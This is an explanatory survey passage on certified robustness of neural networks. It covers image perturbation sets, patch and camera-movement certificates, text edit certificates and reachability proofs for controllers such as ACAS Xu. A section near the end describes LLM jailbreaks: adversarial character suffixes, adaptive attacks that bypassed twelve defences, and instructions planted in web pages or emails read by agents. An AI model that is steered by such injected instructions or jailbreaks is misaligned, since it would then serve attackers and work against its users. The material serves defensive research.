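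Suppose an attacker cannot change an image by more than ε, and a user receives an image with a certified radius larger than ε. The original image must lie within that radius, so the classifier gives both images the same label. That label can be wrong only if the classifier would also have mislabeled the original. This argument does not apply to the Shadow Attack, which makes changes larger than the certified radius.

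Certificates can also help attackers. When a certificate rules out any change of class within a certain distance of an input, an attacker can skip that region and search further away. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al., 2023) describes an attack that uses this information. The attack found the smallest successful perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

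They worry more broadly that the word "guarantee" will make users careless about other protections, which would turn certification into "security theater". This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of how users interpret certificates.

### What attackers are free to do

How much these gaps matter depends on whether attackers have any reason to stay inside the ball. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations that would force attackers to stay inside it, and sorted attackers by how freely they can choose their input.

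| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change that nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| Preserve the content of a given input | Streaming a boxing match illegally without triggering a copyright filter |
| Produce something that looks or sounds normal | Wearing a disguise to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Include certain content | Sending spam that still advertises a product, or malware that still works |
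| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Some attackers do not need to stay close to an original input. A spammer can write a new message from scratch, and someone streaming video illegally can add a strange border to the picture because viewers will not mind. Many papers on small perturbations used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over would be easier, and would work in any light and from any angle. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind can also blow them over.

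An attacker who can choose any input may not need to alter one. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack: the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the network makes a mistake. Certified training can make this easier because it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The standard-width contest network for ε = 8/255 misclassifies about 43% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker would need about 2.3 random images on average to find an error. An ordinary network with 95% accuracy would require about 20.

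Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh such errors. An attacker benefits most from errors that are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, even if they are a tiny share of all possible inputs. Losing some ordinary accuracy may therefore be worthwhile, depending on how often attackers appear. In one of the paper's comparisons, a network trained for robustness was better than an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

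Later evidence mostly supports the view that attackers prefer simple methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues make this case in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Outsiders usually cannot see a detector's weights or query it freely, so changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical.

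Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could try random changes to a file and keep the ones that work best. A certificate would cover any search method, including this one, but only while the altered file stayed within the certified set. Malware authors have no reason to stay within that set as long as the program still works.

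Some reported attacks are also poor evidence of the danger in practice. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews alleged real-world cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real criminal's goals. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues add in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is one part of a larger system. However, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that sophisticated attacks never happen, because a successful evasion may go unnoticed.

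Language models are the clearest example of a system whose attackers are not confined to a norm ball. According to *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), attacks on them mainly exploit meaning, sentence structure and context, whereas attacks on images often rely on imperceptible changes. Rando and colleagues explain that an image attack matters only if the picture still shows the same thing, so it makes sense to measure the distance from an original. A harmful answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no original to stay close to and there is no natural limit on the attack. They see little hope of building defences on principled foundations while both the goal and the set of possible attacks remain undefined.

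Most defences for these models therefore rely on testing, and attackers can adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports attacks that bypassed 12 recent defences, most with a success rate above 90%, although the majority of the defences had originally reported rates near zero. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds the same weakness in tests of AI agents, most of which use a fixed attack even though real attackers change their approach after seeing how an agent behaves.

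### What certificates are still good for

These failures are also the best argument for certificates. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences for which later attacks showed that the original papers had overstated the robustness. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that tests of the attacks themselves often have methodological flaws, so a defence may do well only because the attack was weak. Li and colleagues present certification as a way out of the endless cycle of new defences and new attacks, because a sound proof covers every input in its set, including those that future attacks would find. Cullen and colleagues accept this advantage but criticise what people conclude from it about inputs outside the set.

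Norm balls are better suited to sensor noise than to attackers, because attackers look for ways around the limit. If the error in each reading has a known maximum, all possible readings for a given true state form a box, with a separate width for each sensor. A proof for that box covers the errors that engineers expect, but not those caused by a broken sensor or a dirty lens. It also does not cover an opponent who acts through the environment, for example by steering another aircraft into an unusual position.

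Certificates can also be one layer of protection among several. Cullen and colleagues agree in principle that any improvement in security helps, even if it is incomplete, but fear that users will neglect the other layers. They suggest combining certificates with fixed rules, automatic screening and human checks, and argue that the absence of a certificate is the most reliable warning. For instance, a company could accept certified inputs that pass its other checks and have staff review uncertified ones.

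The problem is false alarms. With the standard-width contest network for ε = 8/255, a filter that rejected every uncertified image would also reject about 38% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images that the network classifies correctly. The survey of AI agents calls a defence with a 40% false-alarm rate impractical, even if it stops 95% of attacks. Sending uncertified images to staff instead would avoid losing correct answers, but staff might have to check up to about 65% of the images.

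## Can the certified set be widened to realistic changes in images and text?

Researchers have proved networks robust to rotations, stickers, tiny camera movements and some rewording of sentences, none of which fits in a useful norm ball. Every such proof depends on a mathematical model of the change. As the changes become more realistic, the proofs either require more assumptions about that model or cover a smaller range.

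### Describing a change by a few numbers

Rotating a photograph can alter every pixel, but a single number, the angle, determines all of these alterations. Let κ stand for the few numbers that describe a change, and let g(κ) be the image after that change. The verifier's task is then to prove

for every κ in a chosen range, f(g(κ)) ≥ 0,

where f is the margin, as before. In effect, g becomes the first layer of the network and κ its only input, while the original photograph is a constant inside g.

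Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that enlarging the norm ball works less well because a ball big enough to hold all the rotated images also holds many that no rotation could produce. The bounds then become too loose to prove anything. Working with κ also cuts the number of inputs from thousands to a handful, so a verifier can split the range of κ into small pieces, as it does for ACAS Xu. But the verifier now has to bound g too, so it needs a formula for g.

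### Rotation

To compute one pixel of a rotated image, a program works backwards:

1. It turns the pixel's position back by the angle θ to find the matching point in the original.
2. This point usually lies between four pixels, so the program averages their values and gives the nearer ones more weight.

This averaging, called bilinear interpolation, gives a pixel at horizontal distance u and vertical distance v from the point a weight of max(0, 1 − u) × max(0, 1 − v).

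As θ increases, the point moves along an arc through the original image, and the pixel brightens or darkens. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) notes that the pixel's value is continuous but can have kinks where the point passes from one group of four pixels to the next. Verifiers can handle kinks, as they do with ReLU, but interpolation also makes the bounds loose, which is a greater difficulty.

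Suppose the point can lie anywhere between four white pixels, each with a value of 1. The four weights always add up to 1, so the result is always white. If a verifier uses a separate interval for each weight, each can range from 0 to 1, so their sum can range from 0 to 4. The tightest linear bounds on each weight still allow a sum from 0 to 2. Even after discarding impossible values above 1, the verifier has to allow for any shade from black to white. As with the function h earlier, the bounds are loose because the verifier doesn't keep track of how all the terms depend on the same input.

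A method called DeepG avoids this by treating the whole calculation as one function of θ. For each pixel, it finds a lower bound in three steps:

1. Compute the pixel's value at several sample angles and draw a straight line that stays below them.
2. Calculate a Lipschitz constant L for the gap between the value and the line.
3. Divide the range into pieces of width w and measure the gap in the middle of each. Elsewhere in a piece, the gap can be smaller by at most L·w/2, so lower the line enough to cover the worst case.

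The same procedure produces an upper line. Ordinary bound propagation can then proceed, still using the fact that every pixel depends on the same angle.

DeepG, running on an ordinary processor, took 211 seconds per image to certify MNIST digits against rotations of up to 30° either way. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) reduced this to 0.4 seconds with Super-DeepG, which replaces DeepG's repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel. Both tools certified 98 of 100 digits, all those that the network classified correctly before rotation. On CIFAR-10, both tools certified 65 of 100 images for rotations of up to 10°, compared with 74 that the network classified correctly before rotation. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5°, using a network that had not been trained for rotation.

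Splitting the range can't always make up for loose bounds. FGV, the verifier from *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), uses interval bounds and relies on very fine splitting. On the CIFAR-10 network above, it certified only 23% of images even after dividing the 20° range into a million pieces, while Super-DeepG certified 65% with 20 pieces. On another CIFAR-10 network, trained to suit FGV, both tools certified about 63% in roughly a second per image.

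Many realistic changes have no simple formula. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) lets the user supply examples of altered images, such as in different weather or with dust on the lens, and covers every weighted mixture of them. This doesn't work for a change of viewpoint, because averaging two views of an object produces a double exposure instead of the view from halfway between. Another option is randomized smoothing, which applies the change itself by random amounts, such as different strengths of blur, and takes a majority vote of the resulting predictions. *GSmooth* (2022) extends this idea to more complex changes, but like other forms of smoothing, it certifies only the voting classifier.

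### Patches

Someone who puts a sticker on an object can change only the pixels it covers, but can change them by any amount. The matching perturbation set contains every image that differs from the original only within one square of a given size, anywhere in the image.

A variant of smoothing can certify this set. It classifies many copies of the image, each blank except for one narrow vertical strip, and returns the most common label. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + b − 1 strips of width b. Each of those strips could switch its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, so the patch cannot change the answer if the lead is greater than 2(m + b − 1) votes. In an image 224 pixels wide, with a 19-pixel strip starting at every column, a 32-pixel patch can touch 50 of the 224 strips, so the leading label needs a lead of more than 100 votes. The guarantee has no sampling error because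 the method classifies every strip.

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) made this method practical by using transformers, which can skip the blank parts of each copy. Accuracy on unaltered images was about the same as for ordinary networks, and classification took only two to five times as long as with a standard residual network. The proof assumes a single patch of at most the chosen size, so it doesn't cover two stickers or a bag over the whole sign.

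### Moving the camera

When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones and hide different parts of the background, so computing the new image requires a three-dimensional model of the scene. The MetaRoom dataset uses dense point clouds measured in indoor rooms. A program creates each image by projecting the points towards the camera and keeping the nearest one at each pixel. A slight camera movement can bring a different point to the front and change the pixel abruptly, so this g can be discontinuous.

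The MetaRoom problems in the verification contest avoid this by not giving the verifier g. Ladner and colleagues explain that the designers recorded each pixel's lowest and highest values as the camera moved within its range, and used those limits as the input set. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 problems and refuted six. However, the ranges are around 0.00001 metres, which is less than the width of a human hair, and 0.00025 degrees. The limits also let every pixel vary independently, so the set includes images the camera could not take from any position in its range. Some of the six counterexamples may be such images.

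Durand and colleagues cover far larger movements by assuming that the scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway, and that nothing comes between it and the camera. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a formula that calculates each point's position in one view from its position in the other, using a ratio of simple expressions. If the camera turns without moving from its place, the formula is exact for scenes of any shape. The formula breaks down where the denominator reaches zero, but in their tests this happened only at turns of 72° or more.

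They applied this method to contest networks, using 100 images from each dataset and movements of up to 5°.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling (rotating the picture) | 61% certified | 69% | 0% |
| Turning to one side | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Tilting up or down | 5% | 10% | 0% |

Rolling the camera is the easiest case because it only rotates the image, and training often includes rotations. For sideways turns on MNIST, the share of images certified falls from 76% at 1° to zero at 10°. Some of the traffic-sign results are also zero, but many of those runs timed out, so the zeros don't prove that all the network's answers would change.

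Durand and colleagues also tested a network that tells pilots whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 16% of images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. Nobody had trained this network for robustness, so better figures may be possible.

The flat-scene model also requires inventing part of the image, because turning a camera brings scenery from outside the original photograph into view at one edge. When Durand and colleagues filled the gap with black, they certified 34% of CIFAR-10 images for turns of up to 2.5°. Filling it with a mirror image of the nearby pixels raised this to 42%.

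Robot researchers routinely test much larger camera movements than MetaRoom covers. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) moves the camera by up to 12 cm and 12°, which are respectively 12,000 and 48,000 times the MetaRoom ranges. In *M-WAM* (2026), raising the cameras by 5 cm reduced the success rates of existing robot policies by 39 to 57 percentage points. The new policy lost fewer than seven points, though its designers recalculated the camera's calibration after the move.

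A weaker kind of guarantee can cover part of this gap. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) allows offsets of up to 1 mm along each axis, a hundred times the MetaRoom distance, and up to 1° around each axis. But it draws the offsets uniformly at random. Its guarantee holds with a certain probability for offsets drawn this way and does not cover an opponent who chooses the worst offset.

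### Learning the change from examples

When nobody can write a formula for a change, a neural network can learn to imitate it. This generative model replaces g, and a verifier can handle it because the model consists of the same operations as any other network.

The distribution-shift problems in the contest feed the output of such a model into a digit classifier. The model takes an unaltered MNIST digit and a short code and produces a sheared (slanted) version of the digit. The digit stays fixed while the code varies within a ball around a typical value. The verifier must determine whether the classifier labels every resulting image correctly. Six tools solved all 72 problems, proving 64 and refuting eight.

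These proofs hold only for images that the model can produce from codes inside the ball. If the model never learned to draw a certain slant, the proof doesn't cover that slant, however common it is in real handwriting. The model may also produce distorted digits that no shear would create, and a verifier would count a misclassified digit of this kind as a counterexample.

Shear is a convenient test case because it does have a formula. Super-DeepG can verify it directly, and certified all 100 MNIST digits for the range it tested. With a formula, anyone can compare the learned images with correctly sheared ones. For snow or glare there is no such reference, so the only check is to compare the model's output with more photographs. (The same doubt applies when a generative model stands in for the camera of a controller.)

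### Why text has no small changes

Unlike brightness, a word can't change by a tiny amount. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaptDel* that norm balls don't suit text because texts consist of separate symbols and vary in length. Adding Gaussian noise to a word is also meaningless. A distance that counts changed words tracks meaning poorly, because inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it.

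Language software does turn text into numbers, though. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence, ideally so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. The contest's safeNLP problems use embeddings to bring text back within reach of ordinary verifiers. They concern two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and recognising medical queries that could lead to harmful advice. The designers built each problem as follows:

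1. Take a sentence that the classifier should recognise.
2. Generate variations with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by asking a language model to rephrase the sentence.
3. Convert all of them to embeddings with an existing program, Sentence-BERT.
4. Draw the smallest box, in 30 dimensions, that contains these embeddings.
5. Ask the verifier to prove that a small classifier recognises every point in the box.

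α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proved and 662 refuted. The high share of refutations is striking because the designers had trained the classifiers to resist attacks within such boxes.

A refutation doesn't necessarily mean that a user could fool the classifier, because the verifier's counterexample may not correspond to any sentence a user could type. If two sentences have the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), their box also contains (0, 1), which may match no sentence. A 30-dimensional box has over a billion corners, far more than the number of variations used to draw it.

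The box contains the paraphrases that the designers generated, but other ways of asking the question may fall outside it, where the proof does not apply. The proof also covers only the small classifier, so it gives no protection if Sentence-BERT places a paraphrase somewhere unexpected. Huang and colleagues note that another family of embedding-based certificates, which adds noise to embeddings or reorders them, typically fails to guarantee robustness to even a single edit of the text.

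### Certificates for edits

The alternative is to define the perturbation set on the text itself. The simplest version lets an attacker replace words with synonyms from a fixed list. This set is finite but usually contains too many sentences to check one by one. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four synonyms, there are 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion.

One way to deal with so many versions is certified training. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) bounds how much changes in a text classifier's input can affect its output, and trains the classifier to keep that bound small. *CluCERT* (2025) uses smoothing instead, so it can certify a language model without access to its weights. It makes 1,000 copies of each text, randomly replacing words with synonyms drawn from the dictionary-like database WordNet, words with similar embeddings,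 and specialist word lists. The experiments used ChatGPT-3.5, which is far behind the leading models of 2026. The certificate does not cover attacks that use a word missing from the synonym lists or rearrange the sentence.

Edit distance removes the need for a synonym list. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, usually of tokens (words or pieces of words), that turn one text into another. To certify robustness to these edits, Huang and colleagues delete each token with probability ψ, classify what remains, and repeat many times to find the majority label.

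Deletion works because it often removes the attacker's changes. Suppose ψ is 0.9 and an attacker substitutes r tokens. With probability 0.9ʳ, all the substituted tokens are deleted, and the remaining text is what it would have been without the attack. The share of votes for the leading label can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. If that share was 90%, four substitutions could reduce it to about 56%, which is still a majority, but five could reduce it to 49%. Insertions and deletions do less damage, so the certificate covers any four edits.

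The classifier, however, must work with only a tenth of the text. That may be enough to classify a long review, but a ten-word question would keep only one word on average. AdaptDel therefore varies the deletion rate with the length of the text. On four language tasks, this increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy.

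Thirty orders of magnitude may amount to only about five extra edits. In a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, a single substitution can produce about ten million different texts, and each further edit multiplies the total by millions. Edit distance also ignores meaning, so a certificate for four edits requires the label to stay the same even if one edit inserts "not".

### Certificates against adversarial prompts

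For chatbots, the main concern is jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Some jailbreaks consist of a forbidden request followed by a string of odd characters found by automated search. A defence called SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumed that the added string fails whenever at least k of its characters are changed.

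*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) weakens this assumption by allowing the attack to still succeed after k or more character changes, with a probability of at most ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the random alterations affect at least k characters in 90% of copies. Each copy then gets a harmful answer with a probability of at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%. With 11 independent copies, the chance that a majority get harmful answers is at most about 0.2%.

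But ε is a property of the attack, which the defender doesn't choose. If a new string survives such changes 60% of the time, the same calculation gives a failure rate of about 83%. A jailbreak written in plain English might well survive that often, since language models can read text with a few typos. Image certificates don't depend on an estimate of ε, but this one does, and estimates from known attacks don't bound ε for future ones.

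Newer methods rely on different assumptions. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general and can protect models whose weights are secret. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) randomly removes parts of the user's query while keeping the developer's instructions intact. Its guarantee holds only if the attack is confined to that query. That assumption is reasonable for a simple chatbot, but an agent also reads web pages, emails and files, and an attacker can put instructions in any of them.

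## What must be proved when the network acts in a loop with its surroundings?

When a network acts in a loop with its surroundings, a proof has to cover every state the whole system can enter, because each output affects the next input and a sequence of individually correct decisions can still be unsafe. Even in the most favourable case, where engineers know the equations of the surroundings, current tools can follow only fairly small systems, usually for a few seconds.

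Engineers describe such a system by its state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. The network, π, turns the state x into an action. The dynamics, f, are the equations that turn the state and the action into the next state:

next x = f(x, π(x)).

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual requirement, a reach-avoid property. Every path from a given set of starting states must reach a goal region within a fixed number of steps and stay out of unsafe regions throughout. Simulating only some of the paths can miss a failure, just as testing only some of a network's inputs can.

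### Following every path at once

Reachability analysis computes the reachable set, which contains every state that the system can enter from the starting set. Suppose a robot on a straight track is x metres from a charging point. Every second, a network moves it by −x/2, which halves the distance. The robot may start anywhere between −1 and 1. The simplest kind of tool proceeds as follows:

1. Bound the network's output over the current set. Here the move lies between −0.5 and 0.5.
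2. Push the set through the dynamics. The next position is x plus the move, so it lies between −1.5 and 1.5.
3. Enclose the result in a simple shape from which the next round can start. Here it is already an interval.
4. Check that the shape contains no unsafe state, and repeat.

The robot's true range after one second is −0.5 to 0.5 metres. The computed range is three times as wide because it allows a robot at 1 to move 0.5 to the right, which the network does only at −1. After ten seconds the robot is within a millimetre of the charging point, but the computed bound has grown to 58 metres on either side.

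The error has the same cause as the earlier loose interval bounds on the function h. Linear bound propagation avoids it by writing the move as −x/2 and substituting this into the dynamics, which gives x/2 and the correct range.

Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, compared methods for bounding the states that a system can reach, using a system with two state variables and a controller of ten ReLUs. Bounding the controller and the dynamics separately gave a set with about 650,000 times the area of the smallest box around simulated states. Bounding them together reduced this to about 1,600 times, with slightly less computation. Splitting the starting set into 16 pieces and following each one reduced it to 35 times, in about a quarter of a second. The tightest method reduced it to 13 times but took 11 minutes.

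A tool can also work backwards from the unsafe region and compute which earlier states could lead there. If none of them is a starting state, the system is safe. Disturbances such as gusts of wind complicate this because one state can then have several possible successors. Akinwande and colleagues therefore compute two backward sets. The system is sure to avoid danger if no starting state is in the set of states that might lead to the unsafe region, and sure to reach its goal if every starting state is in the set of states that are certain to lead to the goal. Most tools work forwards because running a network backwards is hard, but Akinwande and colleagues' algorithm, FaBRIC, combines both directions.

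### Why errors grow with time

Each round starts from the enclosure that the previous round produced, including any states that the system could never enter. If every round widens the set by an unnecessary factor of 1.2, the set is about 9,100 times too wide after 50 rounds. A controller that acts ten times a second completes 50 rounds in five seconds, and an uncertainty of one centimetre would grow to 91 metres in that time. With a factor of 1.1 per round, the final set would be only 117 times too wide, so a modest gain in precision at each step makes the final set much narrower.

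The enclosure can add error even when the tool calculates everything else exactly. Suppose the dynamics rotate the state by 45° at each step, and the starting set is an upright square. After one step the true set is a square standing on its corner, and the smallest upright square around it is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates this larger square, and the upright square around the result is √2 times as wide again. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

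More flexible shapes avoid this loss. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses relatives of the zonotope, a flat-sided symmetrical shape stored as a centre and a list of directions in which it extends. Rotating a zonotope gives another zonotope, so the rotation above would cause no error. Curved dynamics and the bends in a network still cause error, because they generally turn a zonotope into some other shape, which the tool has to enclose in a new zonotope.

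The controller also affects how fast errors grow. If a good controller multiplies the distance between neighbouring states by 0.8 at each step, and enclosure multiplies the width of the set by 1.2, the combined factor is 0.96 and the computed set shrinks. If the controller barely draws the states together, the combined factor exceeds 1 and the set computed by the same tool grows uncontrollably within seconds.

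### What the tools managed in 2026

An annual friendly competition, part of the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, tests reachability tools on networks in closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results, from four tools on twelve benchmarks. The organisers supplied the equations for every system. The systems had at most twelve state variables and the controllers had at most a thousand units, far fewer than many networks that verifiers can handle in isolation.

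The table shows how long three of the tools took to complete a proof. "Open" means the tool neither proved nor refuted the property for the full starting set.

| System | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | Open | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | Open |
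| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | Open |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | Open | Open | Open |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Open | Open | Open |

The difficulty depends on more than the number of state variables. CORA verified the quadrotor, with twelve variables, in about half a minute, but could not settle the docking problem, with four. In that problem, a spacecraft approaching another must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it gets closer. Simulated approaches looked stable, but the computed reachable set "explodes over time", as Sasaki and colleagues put it. JuliaReach could prove the property only after the range of starting speeds was halved.

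One reason is that the spacecraft can start very close to the speed limit. At the nearest starting point, about 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest permitted start is 0.396. This gap of 0.007 metres per second leaves almost no room for error in the enclosure. Halving the starting speeds increases it to about 0.2. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the curved shape of the speed limit, which no other benchmark in the competition has.

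In the cart-pole problem, a cart has to balance a pole by moving from side to side. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 rounds. Overestimating the set's width by 2% per round would make it about 20,000 times too wide by the end. CORA verified this controller in 227 seconds, but only with the range of each starting variable reduced to 40% of its original width. With four variables, that leaves less than 3% of the original starting set.

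Splitting the starting set helps, but it soon requires a lot of computation, as splitting a network's inputs does. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour.

Refuting a property is often much easier than proving it. Three tools showed within seven seconds that a controller for a simple aeroplane model, also with twelve state variables, can let the aeroplane leave its safe region. One such flight was enough to refute the property, though CORA and JuliaReach also enclosed that flight in a reachable set so that rounding errors could not invalidate the result.

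Each proof holds only under the assumptions in its model. In the car-following problem, the car ahead brakes with one fixed command, so the proof does not cover a driver who brakes harder. The result can also depend on how the model treats the controller's timing. Three tools verified a pendulum controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, cannot model these separate updates, so its analysis treated the controller as reacting continuously. Under that assumption, the same controller fails, and a simulated run confirmed the failure.

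The organisers reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the set of solved problems hardly changed. JuliaReach became up to four times as fast on some of them after its developers rewrote part of its code.

### Training a controller so that a proof is possible

CORA took 412 seconds to verify one of the two navigation controllers and 2.3 seconds to verify the other. Both controllers steer the same robot past an obstacle to a goal and have two hidden layers of 64 units. The difference in verification time comes from how they were trained. The one that took longer to verify was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The other was trained with a set-based method that makes the controller's outputs less sensitive to small changes in its inputs.

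In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) form a small set around the observed state at each training step, containing every measurement a sensor with bounded error could return. They pass the whole set through the network to obtain a set of possible actions. To the usual loss, which rewards good actions, they add a penalty for the size of the action set. A network with a small action set responds in nearly the same way to neighbouring states, so uncertainty grows more slowly around the loop.

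Wendl and colleagues could verify controllers from set-based training for sensor errors up to nine times as large as with ordinary training. Controllers trained against attacks did better under those attacks, but their provable worst-case performance was no better than that of ordinary controllers. In a separate test, all four reachability tools could verify the set-based navigation controller, while only two could verify the ordinary one. The benefit therefore did not depend on CORA, the tool whose developers had devised set-based training.

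The faster version of the method takes up to about twice as long as ordinary training. It also produces more cautious controllers. A drone trained this way reached its target height more slowly and could perform worse than an ordinary one when sensor errors were small. Wendl and colleagues note that the verification tools do not yet support the dynamics of MuJoCo, a physics simulator commonly used in robotics research, so for a hopping robot in that simulator they could only show that the controller withstood attacks better. They add that a guarantee can become invalid if the equations do not match the real system.

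### Safe decisions, unsafe flights

Every ACAS Xu problem in the neural network contest now has an answer, but those answers do not settle whether the loop is safe. ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems meant to replace the one airliners carry today, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after a reduction by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

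Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each second, the system selects one of them based on its previous advisory and how soon the two aircraft will lose vertical separation. The contest problems that Ladner and colleagues describe cover ten properties. Four are tested on all 45 networks, and the other six on a single network each.

All of these properties cover only single decisions, and another of the 45 networks may cancel an advised turn a second later.

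Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the whole loop is safe. To make the task as easy as they reasonably could, they assumed that sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed each advisory exactly and at once, and that the other aircraft (the "intruder") flew straight at a constant speed. A real system must cope with much more, but it should at least be safe under these conditions. They counted a state as unsafe if it was a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

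Their method works backwards:

1. Divide the unsafe states into about 1.27 million pieces.
2. For each piece, compute exactly which states one second earlier could have led to it under a given advisory.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the ones for which they would have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat with the states that remain. If none remain, the piece is unreachable. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (about 18.5 kilometres), where the system starts to operate, there is a path from a valid starting state to a near-collision.

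Step 3 would normally involve infinitely many states. Bak and Tran avoided this by rounding the state to a grid before it enters a network, which leaves finitely many possible inputs. The verifier can then run the networks on individual inputs instead of bounding their outputs, so the networks' size and type hardly matter. This works because the state has few variables. Whenever the method found a dangerous path, Bak and Tran replayed it on the original system without rounding, and they used a finer grid if the danger disappeared.

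They usually found a near-collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the intruder's way. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back, causing a near-collision that would not have happened without them. A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advice switched from a gentle left turn to a sharp right turn, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. Both values describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs to a network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the failure.

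Bak and Tran did prove that no path leads to a near-collision when the aircraft's speed is limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). At 964 feet per second, they found another counterexample. The proof took 32 minutes and holds for the system with rounded inputs, so anyone relying on it would have to deploy the rounding too.

Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, each batch as large as the set used in an earlier safety study. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions. The protected aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of them, but the backward search found a near-collision at 882 feet per second. When the vertical separation changed during the encounter, only about one batch in 14 would contain a near-collision.

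These results concern an early prototype and do not show that current versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. The analysis also checked for near-collisions only once per second, so the proof of safety at high speed does not cover the moments in between.

Christensen and colleagues study another way to make the compressed table trustworthy. Their "safety net" is a small table of the grid points where the network gives the wrong advisory. The aircraft checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. In their best designs, the network is right for at least 97% of the data, and the combined system for horizontal advisories uses almost a thousand times less memory than the original table. Its advisories match the original table at every grid point, but it must still be proved that the original table keeps aircraft apart.

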